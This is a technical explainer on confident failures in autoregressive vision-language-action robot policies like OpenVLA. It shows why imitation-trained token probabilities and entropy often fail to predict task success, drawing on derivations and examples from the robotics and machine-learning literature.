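# Confident failures in autoregressive robot policies and their causes

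## How a robot policy assigns probabilities to its actions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. Developers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of robots carrying out tasks. Roboticists call anything that turns observations into actions a policy, so a VLA is a policy. Some VLAs are autoregressive, which means they produce a movement one token (a symbol from a fixed list) at a time, much as a language model produces a sentence. At each step, the policy assigns a probability to every token on the list. Reading these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, so they are an obvious place to look for a warning that the robot is about to fail. In a confident failure, the robot fails while the probabilities stay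 as high as they are in successful episodes.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this behaviour in simulation. The instruction was "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When the researchers replaced the bottle of dressing with alphabet soup, the arm reached for the soup and grasped it. When they left the spot empty, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stands. When they kept the bottle but changed the instruction to "xxx", the arm still went for the dressing. The paper describes these movements but gives no token probabilities. If the policy had given each token a probability of about 0.97 on the way to the soup, as it might on the way to the dressing, the probabilities would not have shown that the grasp was wrong.

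### One control step of OpenVLA

OpenVLA (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) is the standard example of an autoregressive robot policy. It is an open-source model with seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot episodes. At each step it receives one camera image, 224 by 224 pixels, and an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot". Two vision networks each turn the image into 256 patches, and a small connecting network converts the patches into the format that the language model, Llama 2, uses for words. Llama 2 then processes the patches and words as one sequence and continues it with seven action tokens. Three specify the change in the position of the robot's hand, three specify the change in its orientation, and the seventh controls the gripper.

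Each action token stands for a range of values. For each of the seven action dimensions, Kim and colleagues divided the interval between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training movements into 256 equal bins. With the full range, a few extreme movements would have made every bin wider. Llama's tokenizer reserves room for only 100 new tokens, so they overwrote the 256 least used tokens in its vocabulary with action tokens. All seven dimensions share these tokens, so the same token means a sideways shift at one position in the sequence and a wrist rotation at another.

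At each position the network computes a score for every token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Under greedy decoding, the usual choice in the experiments on OpenVLA's confidence, the policy takes the most probable token. That token joins the input before the network computes the next one. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, write the probability of the $k$-th token at time $t$ as

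$$p_t^{(k)} = p\left(w_t^{(k)} \mid o_t,\; w_t^{(1)}, \dots, w_t^{(k-1)}\right)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation (image plus instruction) and the $w$ terms are the tokens. The probability for the third dimension is thus conditional on the bins already chosen for the first two.

The robot executes the movement, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. The model carries nothing over between cycles because, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) states, its history length is one, meaning that it receives only the current image. If the gripper closed without grasping anything a second ago, the only evidence the network gets is in the current image.

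### Token probability and token entropy

Token probability is the probability of the token the policy selects. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, points out that under deterministic decoding this is simply the largest probability at that position. Token entropy describes the whole distribution. For dimension $d$ at time $t$, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, define it over the 256 bins as

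$$H_{t,d} = -\sum_{v} p_{t,d}(v)\,\log p_{t,d}(v)$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is zero when one bin has all the probability and highest when all bins are equally likely. For the first row below, the sum is $-0.97\ln 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01\ln 0.01$, or about $0.03 + 0.14 = 0.17$ nats.

| Distribution over the 256 bins | Token probability | Token entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
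| 0.97 on one bin, 0.01 on each of three others | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Even split between two bins | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 on one bin, the rest spread evenly over the other 255 | 0.50 | 3.46 |
| Uniform over all bins | 0.004 | 5.55 |

The two middle rows have the same token probability but very different entropies, which is why researchers often compute both. Neither number accounts for the distance between bins. An even split between two neighbouring bins, where the choice hardly matters to the robot, has the same entropy (0.69) as an even split between passing an obstacle on the far left and on the far right.

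Each step yields seven such numbers, which must be combined to get a single score. Godwin uses the mean of the seven token probabilities, and in some comparisons the lowest. *SAFE* (2025), a system for detecting robot failures by Gu, Ju and colleagues, computes four scores: the largest and the average negative log-probability, and the largest and the average entropy. Despite its name, its "max prob." score is large when the least probable of the selected tokens is very improbable. The choice of score changes how confident a step looks. Seven tokens at 0.97 each have a mean of 0.97, but their product, the probability of the complete movement, is about 0.81.

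The scores then have to be combined across hundreds of steps. A failed episode's mean entropy can match that of successful episodes even if the policy's probabilities spread out for two seconds, while its maximum entropy can reflect a harmless spike. Whether a failure counts as confident therefore depends partly on which summary is used. The definition also has no fixed cut-off. It always compares failures with successful episodes, because a token probability of 0.8 may be high for one task and low for another.

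### Wrong object, misread instruction, drift

Confident failures can take several forms, and three of them come up again and again in work on VLAs.

The arm may execute a grasp well but pick the wrong object. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for VLAs, describes mechanically stable, collision-free grasps of an object that is near the one in the instruction and looks similar to it.

The policy may instead misread the instruction. In a case from *InstructVLA* (2025), a fine-tuned OpenVLA missed a negation and grasped the Coke when it should have taken the orange. Perception errors also end with the gripper on the wrong object, so a rule is needed to tell the two apart. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) supplies one in a study of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, neither of which emits action tokens. If the instruction names the object directly and the robot takes the wrong one (the can instead of the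 milk), the error is one of perception. If the instruction identifies the object by its relative position, and the policy interprets "left" or "behind" in the wrong frame of reference, the error is one of understanding. The rule is usable, but it sorts cases by their wording and can't establish what happened inside the network.

The last form is drift through compounding error, in which a small mistake puts the robot in a state that the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes further mistakes. In an example from *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), the robot fails to grasp a black bowl, then moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. *SAFE*, by Gu and colleagues, shows OpenVLA similarly missing a grasp and continuing to the placing movement.

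These examples establish the behaviour. Whether token probabilities stayed high during it is a separate measurement, and one that many behavioural studies never make.

### Confidence in the next action and the chance of success

A policy's token probability, $p(w_t \mid o_t)$, describes only the next movement. The chance of success, $P(Y = 1 \mid \text{history up to } t)$, where $Y$ is 1 if the task ends in success, also depends on everything the robot will do later and how the objects will respond. Training teaches the policy to match the demonstrator's next token and does not use the outcomes of the policy's own attempts.

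It is still reasonable to expect the probability a policy gives its actions to rise and fall with its chance of success. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that a policy is more likely to succeed in familiar states, where it also tends to give its chosen actions high probability. Low probability can indicate an ambiguous or unfamiliar scene, and both make later failure more likely. They treat this as a hypothesis to test and describe a case where it would not hold. After the robot makes an irreversible mistake, such as knocking over the bottle it was meant to shelve, its chance of success is close to zero. The policy may still give high probability to its next movement because that movement is familiar.

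A policy can also give its actions low probability and still succeed. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) construct a task with two steps and two possible actions at each. At the first step, only one action earns the reward, and the expert always takes it. At the second step, the choice makes no difference, and the expert picks at random. A policy that copies the expert perfectly gives its second action a probability of 0.5, yet it succeeds every time. Their practical example is a gripper that opens and closes while the hand moves with nothing in it. If the demonstrators did this at random, the policy's gripper token will have high entropy during those movements, when the gripper's state doesn't matter.

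So a low token probability may be harmless, and a high one may occur in an attempt that can no longer succeed. Testing whether token probabilities are useful on average requires a large set of recorded attempts and a way to score them.

### Rollouts, LIBERO and AUROC

A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, from the start until success or the time limit. Most rollouts in this field come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation tasks. Researchers commonly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks. Three isolate spatial relations, object identity and task goals respectively, and the fourth, LIBERO-10, has long tasks. Each task has 50 starting arrangements, so one pass through a suite gives 500 rollouts. Godwin ran OpenVLA through LIBERO-10 this way and obtained 243 successes, 257 failures and 202,906 control steps. That is about 400 steps per rollout and 1.4 million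 action tokens in total.

The simulator labels each rollout as a success or a failure but does not mark the step where it went wrong, so a failed rollout may begin with a hundred good movements. LIBERO's test tasks are also very similar to its training tasks. Zhou and colleagues note that the instruction, objects and surroundings are the same, and only the starting positions shift slightly. A policy can therefore do well by repeating what it has memorised. Researchers usually have to alter the benchmark to produce many failures in which the policy acts on the wrong object or misreads the instruction.

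The usual measure of how well a risk score separates failures from successes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Suppose the risk score is mean entropy, and two failed rollouts score 0.30 and 0.12 while three successful ones score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The first failure scores higher than all three successes and the second scores higher than only one, so the failure scores higher in four of the six pairs and the AUROC is 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the failures tended to look more confident than the successes.

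We would expect an AUROC near 0.5 if most failures were confident, but such a value does not prove that they were. The AUROC would also be exactly 0.5 if half the failures had higher entropy than every success and the other half had lower entropy than every success. Pooling different tasks can also raise a score's AUROC merely because the score is higher on harder tasks.

AUROC also differs from calibration. A policy's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the rollouts to which it assigns 80% confidence succeed. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues illustrate the difference with the standard example of a predictor that always outputs the average success rate. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it cannot distinguish one rollout from another.

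### Policies that give no token probabilities

All of this applies to policies that emit tokens, including OpenVLA and RT-2, the earlier model whose binning scheme OpenVLA adapted. π0-FAST is also autoregressive, but its tokens encode a chunk of several future movements. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) estimates uncertainty from the probability distribution for each of those tokens. Zollo and Zemel also tested MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA. In UniVLA and NORA, a token represents a learned or compressed piece of movement, so its probability can't be assigned to one axis of the hand.

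Some policies output continuous values instead of tokens. π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, use flow matching: they start from random numbers and adjust them in several passes, along directions the network has learned, until the numbers form a movement. Diffusion policies produce a movement in a similar way, by removing noise. OpenVLA-OFT uses regression, which outputs the numbers directly. It keeps the same language model as OpenVLA. However, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) replaces the layer that scores tokens with a small network that produces continuous values, so OpenVLA-OFT doesn't assign probabilities to action tokens.

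*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes flow matching as the state of the art, but adds that flow-based policies have no built-in measure of uncertainty. Researchers can draw several actions from π0 and measure how much they differ, as Gu and colleagues did with ten samples per step in *SAFE*. This spread is not a token probability, and it is zero for a deterministic regression policy.

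Many of the best behavioural experiments come from policies that have no token probabilities to record. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 with counterfactual instructions, which are feasible requests for a task other than the one paired with the scene in training. It counted how often the gripper touched the object in the instruction and how often it reached for the familiar one. Results like these show how policies behave after learning from demonstrations that pair scenes with particular tasks, and they give some reason to expect the same of OpenVLA, which learned from similar data. Zhou and colleagues offer a little direct support, since the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 both fell to zero when they moved objects more than 0.2 units from their usual positions. The inference covers only movements, because a study of π0 cannot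 show whether OpenVLA would have given its tokens a probability of 0.97 or 0.40 while reaching for the wrong object.

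## What training by imitation makes those probabilities mean

When OpenVLA gives a token a probability of 0.97, that number is an estimate of how often the demonstrators chose that token in similar situations, not of how likely the task is to succeed. This follows from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

### The loss and its minimum

At each training step, the network receives an image, an instruction and the demonstrator's own earlier tokens, and outputs probabilities for the next token. (Supplying the demonstrator's tokens instead of the network's own guesses goes by the name of teacher forcing.) *Coarse-to-Control* (2026), which describes an autoregressive VLA that emits planning tokens before its movement tokens, uses the standard loss:

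$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log \pi(w_k \mid o, w_{<k})$$

Here $w_k$ is the demonstrator's $k$-th token, $w_{<k}$ are the tokens before it and $o$ is the observation. A demonstrator's token adds 0.03 to the loss if the policy gives it a probability of 0.97, and 4.6 if the policy gives it a probability of 0.01.

Now fix one situation, including the earlier tokens, and call it $o$. Let $\pi_E(a \mid o)$ be the share of demonstrators who choose token $a$ there. The expected loss is the cross-entropy between the demonstrators and the policy. Adding and subtracting $\sum_a \pi_E \log \pi_E$ splits it into two parts:

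$$-\sum_a \pi_E(a \mid o)\log \pi(a \mid o) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_a \pi_E(a \mid o)\log \pi_E(a \mid o)}_{\text{entropy of the demonstrators}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_a \pi_E(a \mid o)\log\frac{\pi_E(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}}_{\text{KL divergence from demonstrators to policy}}$$

The policy does not affect the first part. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and reaches zero only when the policy's probabilities equal the demonstrators' frequencies. Minimising the loss therefore means matching those frequencies. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) states the same equivalence for imitation learning in general, where the method is known as behavioural cloning.

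Suppose 70% of demonstrators steer left around a mug and 30% steer right. The entropy of this split is 0.61 nats. A policy that assigns probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 has an expected loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A policy that assigns 0.95 and 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.93, and the extra 0.32 is the KL divergence between the demonstrators' split and the policy's probabilities. The loss is just as high if the left-hand route is much safer. Outcomes affect training only through the choice of recordings, since developers mostly train on demonstrations that succeeded.

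The loss also doesn't depend on how bad a wrong movement would be. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of how to turn robot actions into tokens, points out that teacher forcing encourages exact matches without limiting the damage from a mismatch. With OpenVLA's bins, moving 0.03 of probability from the demonstrator's bin to the one next to it raises the loss by the same amount as moving it to the bin at the far end of the range.

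Training optimises the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's token. There is no demonstrator while the robot is running, so a monitor uses the probability of the token the policy selected. A policy that puts 0.97 on the wrong token therefore scores very well on the monitor, though its loss would be high if anyone could compute it. The two probabilities are the same when the policy selects the token the demonstrator would have chosen, but whether it has done so is what the monitor is meant to determine.

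Finally, the loss covers only situations that demonstrators reached. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) distinguishes behavioural cloning, which matches the expert's choice of action in a given state, from imitation methods that also match which states the expert visits. The derivation doesn't determine what the robot's probabilities should be once it strays from the demonstrated situations, and compounding error can take it far from them.

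### Likelihood against value

Reinforcement learning has a separate quantity for how likely an attempt is to succeed. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the value function $V(s)$ is the probability of eventual success from state $s$ under a given policy. The related function $Q(s,a)$ is the probability of success after taking action $a$ in that state.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that, among predictors of success during a rollout, the policy's value function has the lowest expected Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the prediction at time $t$ and the final outcome. If 30 out of 100 rollouts that share a history succeed, the best prediction at that point is 0.30, whether the policy gives its next token a probability of 0.40 or 0.99.

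One might hope that training only on successful episodes would bring the two quantities together. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this practice, and the result is instructive. Start with a policy $\pi_0$, keep the episodes that succeed, and train a new policy $\pi_+$ to predict the actions in them. By Bayes' rule, the optimum is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

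Outcomes now affect the probabilities, but only through how actions compare within the same state, because the state's chance of success, $V(s)$, divides out. The table shows this for two states in which $\pi_0$ is equally likely to pick either of two actions.

| | Promising state | Nearly hopeless state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success after action 1 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| Chance of success after action 2 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
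| Value of the state under $\pi_0$ | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Probability of action 1 under $\pi_+$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The new policy has identical token probabilities in both states, although its chance of success differs by a factor of a hundred. Filtering still helps the robot, and Russo proves that the exact version of $\pi_+$ never succeeds less often than $\pi_0$, but filtering doesn't make the token probabilities a forecast of success. The formula assumes that success is possible from every state. If $\pi_0$ never succeeds from a state, the filter removes every episode that includes it, so the training data contain nothing about that state.

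### A missed grasp that looks like a successful one

Suppose a policy is trained to put a bowl on a plate, and the demonstrations contain 1,000 images in which the closed gripper is just above where the bowl stood. In 950 of them, the next sideways token starts the move to the plate, so the loss is lowest when the policy gives that token a probability of 0.95.

In the current rollout, the fingers have closed beside the rim, and the bowl is still on the table, mostly hidden behind the gripper. If the network represents this image in nearly the same way as the 1,000 from the demonstrations, "carry to the plate" again gets about 0.95. But the gripper is empty, so the attempt can succeed only if the policy comes back for the bowl. If 2 out of 100 such rollouts succeed, the value is 0.02. Both numbers can be accurate, because 0.95 is how often demonstrators carried the bowl to the plate after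 images like this one, and 0.02 is how often the policy finishes the task from its current state. Godwin calls this a training mismatch.

The example depends on two conditions, and neither always holds. The image has to look like a successful grasp to the network, which is more plausible with OpenVLA's single camera than with a close view from the wrist. The demonstrations also have to contain few retries. If they also included 200 similar images in which the demonstrator noticed an empty gripper and reopened it, a network unable to tell the cases apart would do best by lowering the probability of "carry" to 950/1,200, or 0.79. A network that could tell them apart would correctly give reopening a high probability when the gripper was empty.

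A robot can still complete the task after some missed grasps. *LIBERO-RECOVER* groups together the mildest failures, which leave the objects about where they should be, so the robot only needs to try again. From these states, π0-FAST, an autoregressive policy, completed between 24.5% and 56.9% of the tasks, depending on the suite. The value of 0.02 applies to a policy that nearly always continues to the plate.

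### When the scene already identifies the task

A policy can also learn the wrong rule from demonstrations that it fits perfectly. Suppose every training scene came with a single task, as the salad dressing scene from *LIBERO-PRO* always came with the instruction to put the dressing in the basket. A policy that looks only at the image can then predict the demonstrator's tokens as well as one that also reads the instruction. Statisticians call this underspecification, meaning that several rules fit the data equally well but make different predictions on other inputs.

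Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, express the condition with conditional entropy. Let $T$ be the task, $s$ the scene and $\ell$ the instruction. In the LIBERO training data, apart from the Goal suite,

$$H(T \mid s) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(T \mid \ell) \approx 0$$

so either input alone usually reveals the task. How much would a policy lose by ignoring the instruction? Write $v$ for the image. The lowest expected loss is $H(a \mid v)$ for a policy that reads only the image and $H(a \mid v, \ell)$ for one that reads both. Their difference is the conditional mutual information $I(\ell; a \mid v)$. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that it can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known:

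$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

If the image determines the instruction, the right-hand side is zero and reading the instruction does not lower the loss. If two instructions are equally common in a scene, reading the instruction can lower the loss by up to 0.69 nats per action when the tasks require different movements, so training favours a policy that uses language.

Lian and colleagues also give the argument in Bayesian form:

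$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v)\,\frac{p(\ell \mid a, v)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

The first factor describes what demonstrators usually do in this scene, and the fraction corrects for the instruction. In the salad dressing scene, the familiar instruction has probability 1 whether or not the action is known, so the fraction is 1 and only the first factor remains. For an instruction to fetch the soup, which nobody demonstrated in that scene, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the fraction is undefined. The demonstrations therefore don't determine what the policy should do, and whatever the trained network does comes from its architecture, its earlier training or chance.

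In the extreme case, a policy makes no use of the instruction, and its token probabilities stay exactly the same when the instruction changes. If it assigned 0.97 to the reach for the dressing before the change, it still assigns 0.97 afterward, and the entropy is also unchanged, so no summary of those probabilities could reveal the error.

Real policies are less extreme. Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions on two varied sets of real-robot recordings. Its loss levelled off at 0.13, against 0.08 for the version with instructions, so language carried some information. These are flow-matching losses from a continuous-output policy and can't be converted into nats. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, a policy without instructions mostly fails. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that all five continuous-output VLAs they examined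 represented the instruction internally, but four gave it less weight than vision whenever the scene revealed the goal.

Equal loss allows the shortcut but doesn't explain why training would arrive at it. Fang and colleagues suggest that visual tokens may outweigh the text, because an input contains dozens of language tokens and often hundreds or thousands of visual ones. They also note that a scene usually allows many tasks, while developers record only a few of them. This makes the shortcut plausible, though the token-count argument remains a conjecture.

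Chen and colleagues also describe the opposite shortcut. Since the instruction also identifies the task, a policy can use it to select a familiar kind of movement and then adjust the details by sight. If somebody swaps two objects and repeats the familiar instruction, the policy may track the object now in the usual place. Recording more copies of the same pairings wouldn't help. The data would need to pair the same instruction with visibly different scenes that require different actions. Chen and colleagues first tried mirroring scenes front to back, but the images were too similar, and success on the ordinary tasks of one suite fell from 94% to 24%.

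### Uncertainty about which function is right

Because the data underspecify the policy, several functions fit them, and training produces one. The policy's probabilities describe the spread of actions under that function. They don't account for the possibility that a different function is correct.

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data (demonstrators pass the mug on either side), and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to settle the answer. More demonstrations reduce only epistemic uncertainty. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) argue that a single model's entropy cannot, by design, express uncertainty about the model's own function.

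Two networks might fit the demonstrations equally well but disagree on a new instruction in a familiar scene, with one assigning 0.97 to moving left and 0.03 to moving right, and the other doing the reverse. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.13 nats, so each network appears confident. Averaging the predictions gives an even split, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The additional 0.56 nats measures the networks' disagreement, which can't be detected by running only one of them.

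Running several policies takes a lot of compute and doesn't guarantee disagreement, since networks with similar training often converge on similar functions. If they all learn the same visual shortcut, they will agree on the wrong object. Keller and colleagues therefore measure how far an observation is from the demonstrations in the internal representations of SmolVLA, a flow-matching policy. They also concede that a single model's entropy may correlate with how well the data cover a situation. The training objective doesn't ensure this correlation, so it should be measured for each policy.

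### Softmax confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks concentrates probability on one output, rather than flattening out, when the input is far from the training data.

A ReLU network is built from linear operations and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region its output scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant. Now take an input $x$ and scale it up to $\alpha x$. Beyond some $\alpha$ it never leaves its last region, so the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax exponentiates those gaps. For almost every direction, Hein and colleagues show that

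$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

where $f_k$ is the score of class $k$. With two classes whose scores separate by 0.5 for each unit of distance, the winning probability is 0.73 after 2 units and 0.993 after 10. The theorem needs one mild condition, that no two classes have identical linear parts within a region. Dividing all scores by a constant "temperature", a common fix for overconfidence, doesn't change the limit.

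The theorem's proof requires inputs that can grow without bound, but pixel values are bounded, and Hein and colleagues say the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. OpenVLA's language model also contains attention and normalisation layers, which break the piecewise linear structure the proof relies on, and normalisation stops internal vectors from growing indefinitely. So the theorem shows that softmax probabilities don't have to fall as inputs move away from the training data, but it doesn't predict that OpenVLA's will stay high in an unfamiliar kitchen.

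Networks can also be designed or trained to avoid high confidence far from their training data. Hein and colleagues show that networks built from radial basis functions, which respond only near stored points, return to almost uniform probabilities far away. They also train ordinary image classifiers to be unsure about noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability takes over as the input moves away from the data. Ordinary imitation training includes no similar measures. Besides, many robot failures happen close to the data. A missed grasp, for example, is a problem because its image looks so much like the training images.

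### Early tokens and later certainty

An autoregressive policy may split its probability between options for one token and then give a high probability to every later token. Suppose two identical cups stand to the left and right of the hand, and the first token, which sets the sideways shift, is an even split between them. The policy picks left. Every later token is conditional on that choice, and demonstrators who went left all moved in much the same way, so each of the remaining six tokens gets a probability of 0.97. The mean over the seven tokens is 0.90, but the minimum is 0.50, which still reflects the even split on the first token.

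One step later, the hand is closer to the left cup. The policy has no memory, but the new image shows where the hand is, and in the demonstrations a hand in that position usually continued left. The policy therefore gives even the first token a high probability. If a rollout lasts 100 steps and only the first three contain an uncertain token, the mean probability over all 700 tokens is 0.968, compared with 0.970 for a rollout with no uncertain tokens. Tang and colleagues call this dilution the averaging trap.

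How much an early token determines depends on the order of the tokens. In OpenVLA, the first token encodes only a small sideways movement, so the policy commits to a course mostly through the changing position of the hand. π0-FAST instead uses a tokenizer, which Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) describe in *FAST*, that converts a chunk of movement into frequencies and places the low ones first. These give the overall shape of the motion, so the first few tokens largely determine where the arm will go and the later ones add detail. *Coarse-to-Control* makes the order explicit by generating the plan before any executable token.

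Teacher forcing can also make the deciding token harder to learn. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) studied sequence models on star-shaped graphs, which have several arms leading out from a centre. The model must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Only the first step requires planning, because after that the arm continues only one way. In training, the model sees the correct first step before it predicts the second, so it can learn to follow arms without learning to choose one. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) summarises the problem as too little training signal for the crucial early decision. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that infinite data wouldn't remove the shortcut.

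The graph result shows how a model can produce a long run of near-certain tokens on the way to the wrong endpoint, though it isn't a measurement of a robot. A model that can't plan should still be uncertain at the first step, where it should spread its probability over the graph's arms. A score based on the least certain token could catch this failure, unless the policy also has a shortcut that makes it confident about the wrong first step.

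### Copying recent motion

Some tokens are easy to predict because robots move smoothly. Suppose the value of one action dimension rises by 40 bins in a second. At 5 actions per second, each token is 8 bins above the last. At 400 actions per second, the value changes bins only 40 times in 400 tokens, so repeating the previous token is right 90% of the time. A policy could then give its tokens a probability of 0.9 without using any input from the scene.

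Pertsch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small autoregressive network that had to draw a smooth curve through four given points. They varied only the number of samples per curve, from 25 to 800, and encoded each sample as one binned token. The error rose steeply with the sampling rate until the network repeated its first value. They argue that the training signal depends on how much new information each token adds to the tokens before it, which approaches zero as the time between samples shrinks. The FAST tokenizer removes much of this redundancy by compressing the chunk before training.

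A policy can copy earlier actions only if it has information about them, so this argument applies most directly to policies that emit long chunks of binned actions or receive their own history. It applies less directly to OpenVLA, which emits one movement at a time, receives no earlier actions as input, and runs at a low frequency. But the previous action can also leave a trace in the image, which may be enough for a policy to copy it.

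de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car. A policy learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, because drivers who are braking usually continue to brake. The policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it never starts braking, since the light comes on only after the brake. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to attend to the pedestrian and drives better.

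The same researchers tested the idea by printing the previous action on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, this lowered both the policy's loss on held-out demonstrations and its score in the game. They cite a similar result from simulated driving in *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received its recent path had lower (better) perplexity on held-out data than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989), but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. None of these policies was a VLA, but the results are direct evidence that better imitation fit can accompany worse control, even when the test data come from the same experts.

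*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats repeating the previous action as a widespread special case of causal confusion. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that one earlier work rejected causal confusion and attributed the problem to the shift in inputs that occurs when a policy's actions affect what it sees next. In the 2026 paper's own setup, copying the input solves the imitation problem exactly, so more data can't remove the copying. Under either explanation, token probabilities can be high simply because the motion is easy to continue.

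For a robot arm, the equivalent of the brake light would be a closed gripper. Demonstrators who have closed the gripper nearly always keep it closed while lifting and carrying. A policy can therefore give its next gripper token a probability near 1 based on the position of the fingers alone, whether or not there is a bowl between them.

### Why familiarity can still make the probabilities useful

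Token probabilities may still be informative about success. If a policy matched the demonstrators in every situation it reached, and started from the same arrangements, its rollouts would be statistically the same as theirs, so it would succeed as often as they did. Zollo and Zemel expect a weaker version of this, in which familiar states, high probabilities and success tend to go together.

Low token probability in unfamiliar arrangements helps a monitor detect failures only if the policy fails more often there. Suppose a policy runs 60 rollouts in familiar arrangements and 40 in unfamiliar ones, and its mean token probability is high in the first group and low in the second. If 90% of the familiar rollouts and 40% of the unfamiliar ones succeed, 24 of the 30 failures have low probability. The AUROC for failure is 0.79, counting ties as half, which is a useful signal even though the other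 6 failures are confident. If both groups succeed 60% of the time, the AUROC is 0.5, although the probabilities still separate familiar from unfamiliar arrangements perfectly.

The argument therefore holds only if unfamiliarity lowers both the probabilities and the success rate. It works best when demonstrators acted consistently, because a spread-out distribution then indicates a strange situation rather than a free choice between good options. It is weaker when the policy handles new situations well. Keller and colleagues discuss why unfamiliarity doesn't imply failure, and they found that the usual evaluation on LIBERO-10 mostly measures how well a score identifies tasks with better coverage in the training data. A score can do that well and still be poor at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The argument doesn't hold for failures that look familiar to the network,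 such as an empty gripper above the bowl's usual place or a practised reach for the dressing after a request for soup.

A sequence of action probabilities can contain information about whether a rollout will succeed, which is different from what a single probability means. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on the action probabilities from rollouts with known outcomes, including rollouts by OpenVLA. Its estimates of success were competitive with those of detectors that use the policy's internal features. However, the network needed labelled successes and failures to learn to extract this information.

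## Compounding error in theory, and fit against success on real robots

Compounding error can carry a robot into situations its training never covered, so a policy running on its own can do worse than you would expect from its fit to the demonstrations. Theorists have derived bounds on this gap, and a few groups have measured it.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, where each step costs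 between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert.

The square arises because a mistake also affects the steps after it. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps and never recovers from one. Its chance of completing all 100 steps without a mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. A mistake at step 10 also puts the robot off course for the next 90 steps, while one at step 90 affects only the last 10. On average, the robot spends about 37 steps off course. If each mistake affected only one step, the average would be 1.

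When mistakes are rare, doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the number of steps a policy spends off course. A policy with a 0.1% chance of a mistake per step spends about 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task.

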